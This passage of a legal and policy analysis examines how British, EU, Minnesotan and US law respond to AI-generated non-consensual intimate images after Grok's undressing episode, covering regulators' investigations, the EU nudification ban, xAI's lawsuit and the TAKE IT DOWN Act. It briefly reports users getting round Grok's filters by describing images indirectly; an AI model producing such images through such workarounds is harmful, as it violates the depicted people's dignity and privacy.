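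Suppose a man replies to a colleague's holiday photograph on X and asks Grok to undress her. The new picture appears as a post. The Act treats AI-made content that users share on a platform like anything else they post, as Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* explains. X therefore has to guard against the picture and take it down. If he uploads the photograph to Grok's standalone app instead, he can get the same picture, but the duties on illegal content generally do not apply, because he has not shared it with another user and Grok did not find it through a search. If the picture is pornographic, the app must check his age, which protects children who might use the app but does not help the colleague. If he then posts the picture on X, the duties apply again, but they fall on X, where it appeared.

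The man using the app is breaking the law. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 creating or requesting one has also been a crime. The coverage gap concerns xAI, which could have made the app refuse. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It was considering only whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks.

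Parliament has since given ministers the power to close this gap but has not legislated to close it. On 16 February the government announced that it would bring chatbots under the Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In March the House of Lords voted for a harsher measure, which would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains.

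The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, ministers may now impose the existing duties on AI services through regulations. Law firms disagree about what happened to the Lords' proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a chatbot offence, while Osborne Clarke describes narrower offences aimed at tools for making intimate images or sexual images of children. In May, Stephenson Harwood still expected the change to the Online Safety Act to come through regulations (*AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*), and it is unclear whether ministers have made any.

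Extending the Act to chatbots would also be difficult. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he considered too prescriptive already. His objection has some force, because many of the existing duties are designed for posts that a platform can find and delete, whereas the best chance to prevent harm from a chatbot comes before it generates an image.

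### Ofcom's investigation since January

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* reports that the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, welcomed the investigation and said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay". The following week Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it announced an audit in which its staff would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could therefore observe a good deal without relying on information from X.

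There was no finding on Grok in spring or summer. In May Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, but these were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

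On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts whose owners had not proved their age could get past X's age checks and view pornography. X changed its systems immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that protect children from harmful but legal content, without deciding whether X had broken them. The flaw had no direct connection with the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. The case still covers the duties on illegal content, which apply to intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

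The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase, in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. But in early December, nearly eleven months after opening the case, Ofcom still listed the investigation as open on its case page and promised an update "later this year". It had not issued a provisional notice, which sets out a suspected breach and Ofcom's evidence. X would have the right to answer such a notice before Ofcom made a final decision.

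### The EU's case and the missing risk assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes more duties on the largest platforms, including X. Every year X must identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and to minors, and gender-based violence. It must also assess these risks before it launches a function that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

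The Commission also moved fast at first. On 8 January it extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened a formal case on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risks "seem to have materialised" (quoted in Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). The Commission also widened an investigation begun in 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

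Legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle has since examined X's three annual risk reports under the Act. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. She examined how closely the chatbot and the network are tied, legally and technically, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. In either case, X should have assessed it. AI Forensics had noted in January that X's reports identified generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not mention the generative AI built into X's own product.

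This is strong evidence that X neglected a duty, though the Commission might still accept a narrower reading of what the service includes. It is weaker evidence that a proper assessment would have prevented the images. In one of its reports, X discussed child sexual abuse material, judged its own controls adequate and rated the material's spread a "low risk item". It might well have judged Grok just as leniently. The duty works only if somebody outside the company challenges its assessments. The Commission had received at least the earlier reports before December 2025 and could have seen that they left out Grok.

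The European Union's Digital Services Act has much the same coverage gap as the British law. AI Forensics observed that the Act did not cover Grok's website and apps in January, so a company under pressure over what happens on X could leave the same abilities available on the website and apps.

### Privacy law and criminal law

Data protection law does not have this limit, because it applies when a company processes personal data, whether or not anyone publishes the result. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers how xAI developed Grok, how the companies used it, and whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images of real people. A general privacy law thus let a British regulator investigate xAI over the same images, which Ofcom could not do.

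Outside Europe, Canada's privacy commissioner had by June published preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in proper protections from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of WIRED's reporting. The commissioner had also seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

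French prosecutors were the quickest to act, widening an existing investigation of X on 2 January after two members of parliament complained, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. They later sent a report about Musk to the US authorities, according to a headline in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). In the United States, victims have sued xAI, and *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued its new owner, SpaceX, in November.

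### Investigations within weeks, no finding after months

People who think existing law is enough can point out that French prosecutors, Ofcom and the Commission all acted in January without a new statute, within four weeks of Musk's bikini picture. X changed its product during that time, and the proportion of revealing images fell from about half to under a tenth. It is hard to know how much these authorities contributed to the change, because Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok on 12 January, California's attorney general opened an investigation two days later, and there was an international outcry. X had also limited the feature to paying users before Ofcom opened its case, which, as AI Forensics complained, made money from the feature instead of removing it.

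The rest of the year supports the critics. The Center estimates that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute for eleven days. No regulator that must gather evidence and hear the company's defence can reach a decision that quickly, and a fine in 2027 will not retrieve the pictures. Both laws nevertheless applied early enough, because they required X to assess its risks before anyone was hurt. No regulator had made X do this, so for the images on X the larger failure was in enforcement, and it began before the first investigation.

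Delay also matters more because the conduct has continued. The News International reported that Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented. In June, according to InternetUA, WIRED found users getting around the filters by describing images indirectly, then posting some of the results on X. X removed some of those posts after WIRED asked about them.

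Ofcom says in its defence that such investigations typically take months and that only a fair process produces decisions that "stick". X's record in court suggests that Ofcom is right to be careful. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in an older case under the Digital Services Act that partly concerned its blue checkmarks. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A hasty decision on Grok would give X's lawyers more to attack. Slow enforcement can eventually work, as it did in July when the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the faults behind that fine.

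But that investigation took two years. At the same pace, the Commission would decide the Grok case around January 2028, not counting any appeal. Vergnolle chose the case as a test because it includes sexual images of children, which are the most clearly illegal kind of content. If regulators cannot enforce the law here, she argues, they are unlikely to enforce it against disinformation or addictive design.

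She also doubts that new provisions are the best answer while the existing ones go unenforced. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, with the Commission's case still undecided. The ban may help with Grok's app, which the Digital Services Act did not cover. The duties covering the images that Grok posted on X were already in force when users requested those images.

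## Bans on AI tools that undress people

British law punishes someone who uses Grok's standalone app to digitally undress a colleague, but it did not require xAI to make the app refuse. Legislators in the European Union, Minnesota and Britain have since targeted the companies that supply such tools. Their laws regulate what the software can produce as well as the resulting content.

Platform law mostly assumes that users make the posts and the platform provides hosting, search and recommendations. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this assumption did not hold on X, where a user typed a few words and the platform's own product made the picture. Taking the picture down "treats the symptom rather than the cause", because the software can make another just as easily. The article similarly objects to X blocking certain prompts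 only in some countries. A block in Britain does little for a British woman if someone abroad can make the picture and send it to people she knows.

The article favours a product safety approach, which would judge a model by its foreseeable harmful uses, and suggests that tools for writing malware could come next. But it predicts that existing laws will bring the fastest results, because people already agree that these images are wrong, and it doesn't conclude that governments need new statutes. Its example, Ofcom's use of the Online Safety Act, is only partly convincing because the Act largely left out the standalone app.

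Regulating capability is also difficult in practice, because a model seldom has a separate ability to undress people that its developer could remove. A model that can edit photographs and draw anatomy accurately enough for a medical illustration can probably also undress people in photographs. Legislators therefore had to decide which tools to ban outright and which to allow with precautions.

### The EU's three routes to liability

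The EU ban is part of a law meant mainly to lighten regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Legislators added the ban during negotiations, and Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted the ban into Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

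The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that depict, without the person's explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. Under the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The recitals exclude cartoonish bodies and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. The ban would therefore not cover a picture that only puts a woman in a bikini, a typical request in the Grok episode. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent.

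A company or person can break the ban in three ways:

1. Supplying a system in the EU whose intended purpose is to make such material.
2. Supplying a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
3. Using any system for the purpose of making it.

The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the AI Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. A business that runs a website for undressing women in photos would be liable under the ban, but national criminal law usually covers a man who does it for his own amusement.

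Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing app with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face €700 million. Losing the European market would probably hurt the small operator more than the fine.

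National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the Commission has the enforcement powers, and under the recitals it should start with the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. That may not help much in X's case, since Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in the company's assessments.

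The Commission also used the older law on the day the ban took effect. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. It published draft guidelines on the ban the same day, but these are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply without final guidance for at least the first five weeks.

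### How the test applies to three kinds of product

An app marketed for removing people's clothes from photographs falls under the first route, whatever filters it has. Under the recitals, a system intended for such images should reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. An operator who claims that customers upload only pictures of themselves or of willing partners would therefore be expected to show that consent, and a box that the uploader ticks on the other person's behalf would presumably not be enough.

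Bans on such apps are hard to enforce, even though the apps are easy to judge. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Only eight members, all women, appeared in a fake that was still online, but 22 were named on "gateway" pages that link to AI undressing tools, often beside a biography or official portrait. A gateway page is not an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages as well. They also report that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, which may ignore a European fine.

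A general image editor with filters is assessed under the second route. After the Grok episode, its developer could hardly call undressing an unforeseeable use. An authority would then decide whether users can reproduce the result. One bad image after a thousand attempts might not count, but a prompt that works every time probably would. Finally, the authority would assess the safeguards. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

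The developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. In June, WIRED found that users were getting around Grok's filters by describing images indirectly, which requires no technical skill. If a user did the same today and the results exposed someone's intimate parts, xAI's liability would depend partly on how good its filters were by industry standards and partly on how it responded to the report.

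Openly downloadable models are the hardest case. The developer can remove pornography from the training data and train the model to refuse, but a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete any separate filter and train the model further on nude pictures. The developer's liability depends on whether these steps are "significant technical modification". Retraining probably is and deleting one line of code probably isn't, but many cases will fall in between. The recitals say that corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and they mention open-source releases, apparently because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

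A developer who publishes only a model's files could also argue that the ban does not apply to them. Article 5 covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Whoever turns those files into an undressing service would be liable under the first route. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

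### Minnesota's law and xAI's lawsuit

Minnesota's statute is simpler and stricter. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not visible in the original photograph, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which draws on Reuters and CBS reports. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. Legislators passed the bill 197 to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August.

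xAI sued on 27 July. It objected that the statute has no safe harbour, meaning a protection for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also complained that the law covers images to which the person depicted had consented, or that the person had even made, and that the definition of an intimate part includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. TechSpot adds xAI's calculation of what the penalties could mean for a company whose users made 100,000 such images:

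100,000 × $500,000 = $50 billion

A court might never impose anything close to that maximum, but a developer deciding whether to offer an image tool in Minnesota has to consider it.

Masnick (2026) agrees with xAI, though he dislikes Grok. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, he says users of undressing apps deserve to be shunned but calls the statute badly drafted and "ridiculously overbroad". He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test, because it applied only to intentional sharing without consent and had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and education. Masnick also suggests that a ban limited to AI-generated child sexual abuse material might have survived.

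The state's lawyers reply that xAI exaggerates the law's reach. The company had said that a kindergarten teacher could use Grok's image tool to make a dinosaur colouring page. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) answered that the ban does not apply to such a page because it covers only images that are sexual or show other intimate parts. That answer does not address consent. The legislature was hardly thinking of an adult who asks for a nude picture of herself, but if xAI reads the statute correctly, the ban prevents the tool from making one for her.

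On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit. He found that xAI had not shown that the law would cause it irreparable harm, and he also cited the company's delay of almost three months before suing, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. On 2 October a federal appeals court paused the ban while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it provides little indication of whether the statute is constitutional.

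The law seems to have changed xAI's behaviour before Frank's September ruling paused it. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had already changed in the state by then. The threat of large penalties can evidently work faster than an investigation. But a change in one state has the same weakness that *Just Security* identified in national blocks, since someone in Wisconsin could still use Grok to undress a woman in Minnesota.

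The European text avoids all three drafting problems that xAI complained about. It allows images made with consent, lists which body parts count as intimate, and does not penalise the supplier of a general-purpose tool that has adequate safeguards. It might still fail in an American court, where xAI could attack the word "adequate" as too vague.

### The British offences

Britain relies more on criminal law than the EU does. Its offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent applies to private individuals, unlike the EU's ban on use. Going by Osborne Clarke's description, the British offences most like the EU's ban on systems made for this purpose are those in the Crime and Policing Act aimed at tools for making such images.

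For general-purpose tools with weak safeguards, Britain relies mainly on a power Parliament gave ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. Until ministers use it, the supplier of a dedicated undressing app may face prosecution, while the supplier of a chatbot that produces the same pictures may not. For an individual who runs a small app, prosecution is a greater threat than a fine of 7% of its turnover. But prosecutors must still find that person and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is hard if the person is anonymous and abroad.

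### Whether the conduct was already illegal

A common objection to these bans is that making or sharing such images was often illegal already, so governments only needed to enforce the law. European legislators acknowledged in the recitals that the banned conduct may also violate other laws, including criminal law. But they saw an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition" and wanted to make clear what suppliers had to do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

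The legislators have the better argument about standalone apps. The Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's app, and a criminal law aimed at users does not stop the supplier from serving others. Criminal law also varies across Europe. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the publication of certain sexual deepfakes, but they have until June 2027 to comply. The objection to the ban is much stronger for images on X, because X already had duties there that nobody had enforced. The Commission must now enforce the new ban too, while its older case against X remains open.

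The ban could make some cases easier to prove. Ofcom's case against X depends on the company's internal decisions, but an authority enforcing the EU ban against a dedicated undressing app can rely largely on the app's advertising and a few test images. The authority must still examine the safeguards of a general-purpose model, which could take as long as Ofcom's case.

### How good a safeguard must be

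Developers can reasonably complain that they cannot tell from "reasonable and adequate" when they have done enough. Legislators answer that the right measures depend on the system and improve over time, so the law refers to the state of the art and leaves examples to the recitals and guidelines. They also treated this flexibility as a protection for developers. In the recitals, they justify the ban as proportionate partly because a general-purpose tool needs only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

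Even so, the regulation's binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images, while its recitals also accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Suppose a popular service receives three million requests for forbidden images and blocks 99.9% of them. That is a large reduction, but the service still produces 3,000 images, and a woman shown in one of them would not consider that reliable prevention. The final guidelines could set a maximum failure rate or a standard test, though a court may read the article more strictly than the Commission does.

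Liability under Minnesota's law does not depend on the quality of a company's safeguards, so legislators did not have to decide how good those safeguards must be. A developer knows that any forbidden image can lead to a penalty, even if it has built a good filter. If the appeals court objects to that, the state could add a safe harbour, but legislators would then have to set a standard for filters.

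## The US duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours

The European and Minnesotan bans aim to stop software from making intimate fakes, while US federal law applies once someone has published one. Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) after students had used undressing tools on their classmates' photographs. The House vote was 409 to 2, according to LegisLetter's *S. 146*, and President Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made, and this ban took effect at once. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so their duty began on 19 May 2026.

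Section 230, which defeated California's removal law for election fakes, does not stop Congress from creating a removal duty of its own.

### The crime of publishing an intimate image

For an AI-made image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The person depicted must not have consented, and must not have voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting. The image must not be a matter of public concern. The defendant must also have intended or caused harm, which includes psychological, financial and reputational harm.

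For a real image, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained it. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, is not consent to its publication. If the person is under 18, prosecutors need not prove harm, but they must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Older, harsher laws still govern child sexual abuse material.

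| Offence | Maximum sentence, adult depicted | Maximum sentence, minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake image | 18 months | 30 months |

The Act does not punish making an image. A man who uses an app to make a nude image of a colleague and never shares it commits a crime in Britain but not under this law. A defendant might also argue that a picture with a conspicuous "AI-generated" label does not meet the definition of a forgery, since nobody would mistake it for a real one.

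### One request, hour by hour

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a video-sharing site. The site must explain in plain language, somewhere easy to see, how to request removal. The FTC tells companies that requesting removal should also be easy for people without an account.

At 9:30 she sends her request. It must be in writing and include her signature, which can be electronic, her contact details, and enough information for the site to find the picture. It must also briefly state her good-faith belief that the picture is not consensual, with any information that helps the site judge this. She can authorise someone else to send it for her. She does not have to swear to anything or know who posted the picture. If she leaves out the link and the site cannot find the picture without it, the request is not valid and the 48 hours do not start.

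The FTC expects the site to send her a tracking number at this point, though the law firm Wiley notes in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that this goes beyond the text of the statute. The statute requires the site to remove the picture as soon as possible, and by 9:30 on Wednesday at the latest. Within the same 48 hours, the site must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", and she does not have to report each one.

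On Tuesday evening another user crops the picture and posts it again. The cropped version is not identical, so she may need to send a second request, and the site would have another 48 hours to deal with it. She also needs to send separate requests for copies on other sites.

If the original is still online after 9:30 on Wednesday, she can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The FTC cannot delete the picture, because only platforms can do that. It can investigate the site and seek a court order and a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If a company ignored 100 valid requests and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum would be:

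100 × $53,088 = $5,308,800

The Act does not let a victim sue the platform, and it sets no deadline for the FTC to act. It also penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives a company with a decent system some protection when it misses a request.

### Which services must comply

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for material from users, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. It covers nonprofit sites too. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are sites that mainly publish material they select themselves, even if they allow comments on it. The FTC has not yet clarified the duty's limits beyond these exclusions, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

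A chatbot app that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it is not obviously a forum, so the American duty may not cover Grok's standalone app, which British and European platform law also mostly left out. A duty to remove published images is also little help when the maker sends a picture directly to the victim's mother, as one of the first defendants did.

### What the FTC has done

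A week before the deadline, FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to more than a dozen technology companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. On 20 May, the day after enforcement began, the FTC wrote to twelve websites that offer AI undressing, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify' websites* (2026). In its warning letter, the agency cited potential violations, including the lack of any way to request removal, and asked for a reply within 48 hours.

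A footnote to the letter mentions a 2018 case in which the FTC alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent violated its general consumer protection statute. The agency therefore had some power over such sites before the new Act, which added a fixed deadline and a penalty that the FTC can seek for a first violation.

The FTC appears not to have brought a case against any platform under the Act by early December 2026. It filed a lawsuit in October related to sextortion, the use of intimate images for blackmail, but the defendant was a company that had allegedly misled victims by promising to identify the criminals and end the attacks. The agency has also worked on publicity, publishing advice in September on how to report a platform and scheduling an information event for librarians in December.

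The lack of cases could mean that platforms are complying, or that the FTC lacks the staff to check. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency would need more people and better systems to enforce the Act, while its budget stayed flat at $425.7 million, according to Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul*. Figures on complaints and removals would help settle this, but the agency does not seem to have published any.

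### What prosecutors have done

In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published fake pornography of famous women, including politicians, journalists and several countries' first ladies. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the department called this the first seizure of a domain under the Act. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice on French charges. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

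Those figures come to about 22 items per person. Removing them by request would have taken thousands of notices to a site that existed to publish such pictures. In its terms, the site invited any upset celebrity to get in touch, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was there too. A single warrant was much more effective. However, a judge needs only probable cause to issue one, and an operator who is still free can move the files to a new address.

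Beck reported in *The Rabbit Hole*, an article for the newsletter Court Watch, that there were at least three defendants by July 2026. The first was James Strahler of Ohio, who had used AI to make sexual images of former girlfriends and their relatives, and threatened to send the images to the women's friends and families unless he received real nudes. He pleaded guilty in April, and in September he was sentenced to 15 years, according to Cole (2026) in *First ‘Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

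The new crime, publishing digital forgeries, accounts for at most two years of Strahler's sentence, so at least thirteen must come from older offences, namely cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Older law was severe enough, but it was slow to stop him. Ohio has no law specifically about deepfakes, and local police first charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025. He went on harassing women until his federal arrest that June.

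The Act matters more to the other two cases. In *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, the Justice Department alleges that Cornelius Shannon published 360 albums of fake pornography depicting about 90 women, and that Arturo Hernandez published 113 albums depicting about 50. Some of Hernandez's alleged victims were not public figures, and one album started from high school graduation pictures. Cyberstalking law fits a man who torments particular women better than one who posts fakes of strangers for an audience. Prosecutors still use it when there is a campaign against one person. In June, they charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-generated nudes.

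Beck considers the Act useful against the most prolific offenders but questions how well it will work against the ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a few pictures. Such offenders are far more common, and federal prosecutors have less reason to open a case against any one of them. Their victims depend mainly on the 48-hour removal duty.

### False requests and lawful pictures

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than twenty other organisations object to how Congress wrote that duty, according to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*. One problem is that the Act sets no penalty for a false request. US copyright law has had a similar removal system since 1998, but it makes people liable for knowingly false notices and lets the person who posted the material contest a removal, which the Take It Down Act does not. Someone who wants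 to hurt a pornographic performer's income could claim to represent her and report her videos.

The duty to remove images is also broader than the crime of publishing them. If a politician sends an explicit photograph of himself to a junior employee and a journalist posts it, the journalist could argue that posting it was not a crime because the picture is a matter of public concern. The Act's removal provisions have no such exception, so the politician could still demand that the platform take the picture down.

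A platform has little reason to resist him. The Act protects it from claims over a good-faith removal if the circumstances made the publication look unlawful, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Suppose a moderator thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being genuine. If the FTC penalised every failure at the maximum, leaving the picture up would cost the company on average:

5% × $53,088 ≈ $2,654

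Deleting a reported image costs almost nothing. But if the FTC penalised only one failure in a thousand, the expected cost of leaving the image up would fall to $2.65, which is probably less than the cost of reviewing the request carefully. The critics' fear of excessive removal therefore depends on the FTC enforcing the duty actively, and there is little sign of that so far. Large companies may still delete too much to protect their reputations.

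Ted Cruz, who sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate with Amy Klobuchar, says that because of it "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*). This is a good argument for a deadline but a weaker one against penalizing knowingly false requests, since a penalty would not delay an honest victim. However, a frightened fifteen-year-old might not sign a form that threatens her with punishment. Allowing the person who posted the picture to appeal would avoid this problem, since the picture could stay down while the platform considered the appeal.

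### Private messages and selective enforcement

Email is exempt, but the FTC lists messaging services among the platforms the Act covers. Many of these services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message, and the company cannot search messages for copies of a reported image. The company could argue that a private message is not "published", or that it cannot know about copies it cannot see. Both are reasonable readings of the statute, but the FTC adopts neither in its guide for companies. Digital rights groups worry that cautious companies will weaken their encryption or scan pictures on users' phones.

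The remaining objection is that the FTC, which enforces the Act, could, if loyal to the president, pursue platforms he dislikes and overlook the failures of friendly ones. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. That month he also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. There is no evidence yet that the agency has enforced the Act selectively. Its reminder letters went to companies of all kinds, and undressing sites have few political allies. But it has sued no platform, so it has had little opportunity to show favour, and without published figures outsiders could not easily tell if it did.

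### Matching known images

The US duty begins when a victim requests removal. In Britain, Ofcom wants platforms to compare uploads with known intimate images, so that victims do not have to keep finding new copies. Platforms compare the images using hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or brightens the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It compares each square with its right-hand neighbour and records 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a code of 64 digits. The codes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about half their digits, so if two codes differ in only five, the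 pictures are probably versions of the same one.

The company must choose how many differences to allow. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. The FTC recommends hashing but does not require it. It also suggests that platforms share their codes through StopNCII.org, for images of adults, or a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Sharing the codes means that one report can protect the victim on many sites without circulating the picture itself.

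Matching would have stopped few of the pictures that Grok posted in January 2026, because each was new and could not already have been in a database. A hash also cannot show whether anyone consented. If a platform accepts a false request and shares the hash, the performer from the earlier example could lose her videos on every participating site. Matching therefore makes it more important to check requests carefully at the start. Ofcom's approach is still better for a victim whose picture keeps being reposted.

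### A right in one's own face and voice

Removal and matching, as used here, protect people only against intimate images. The NO FAKES Act, the bill that Rothman criticised, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. The version introduced in April 2025 would let people sue and would require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a notice. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it would penalise knowingly false notices. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, which appears to describe this bill, reports that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but believed they could resolve them before a vote in the full Senate.

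Denmark's government proposed a comparable right in June 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. People could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body, and the right would last until 50 years after the imitated person's death. Parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has adopted it.

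A woman whom Grok has depicted in a bikini would benefit most from the Danish approach. The picture is not explicit enough to fall under the EU's ban or the Take It Down Act, but it clearly imitates her body. However, the same right would also cover political fakes, such as Kohls's mock advertisement with Kamala Harris's cloned voice. Platforms would have to decide whether each one was parody, which is much harder to judge within two days than whether a picture shows someone naked.

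## Compulsory labels on synthetic media in the EU and China

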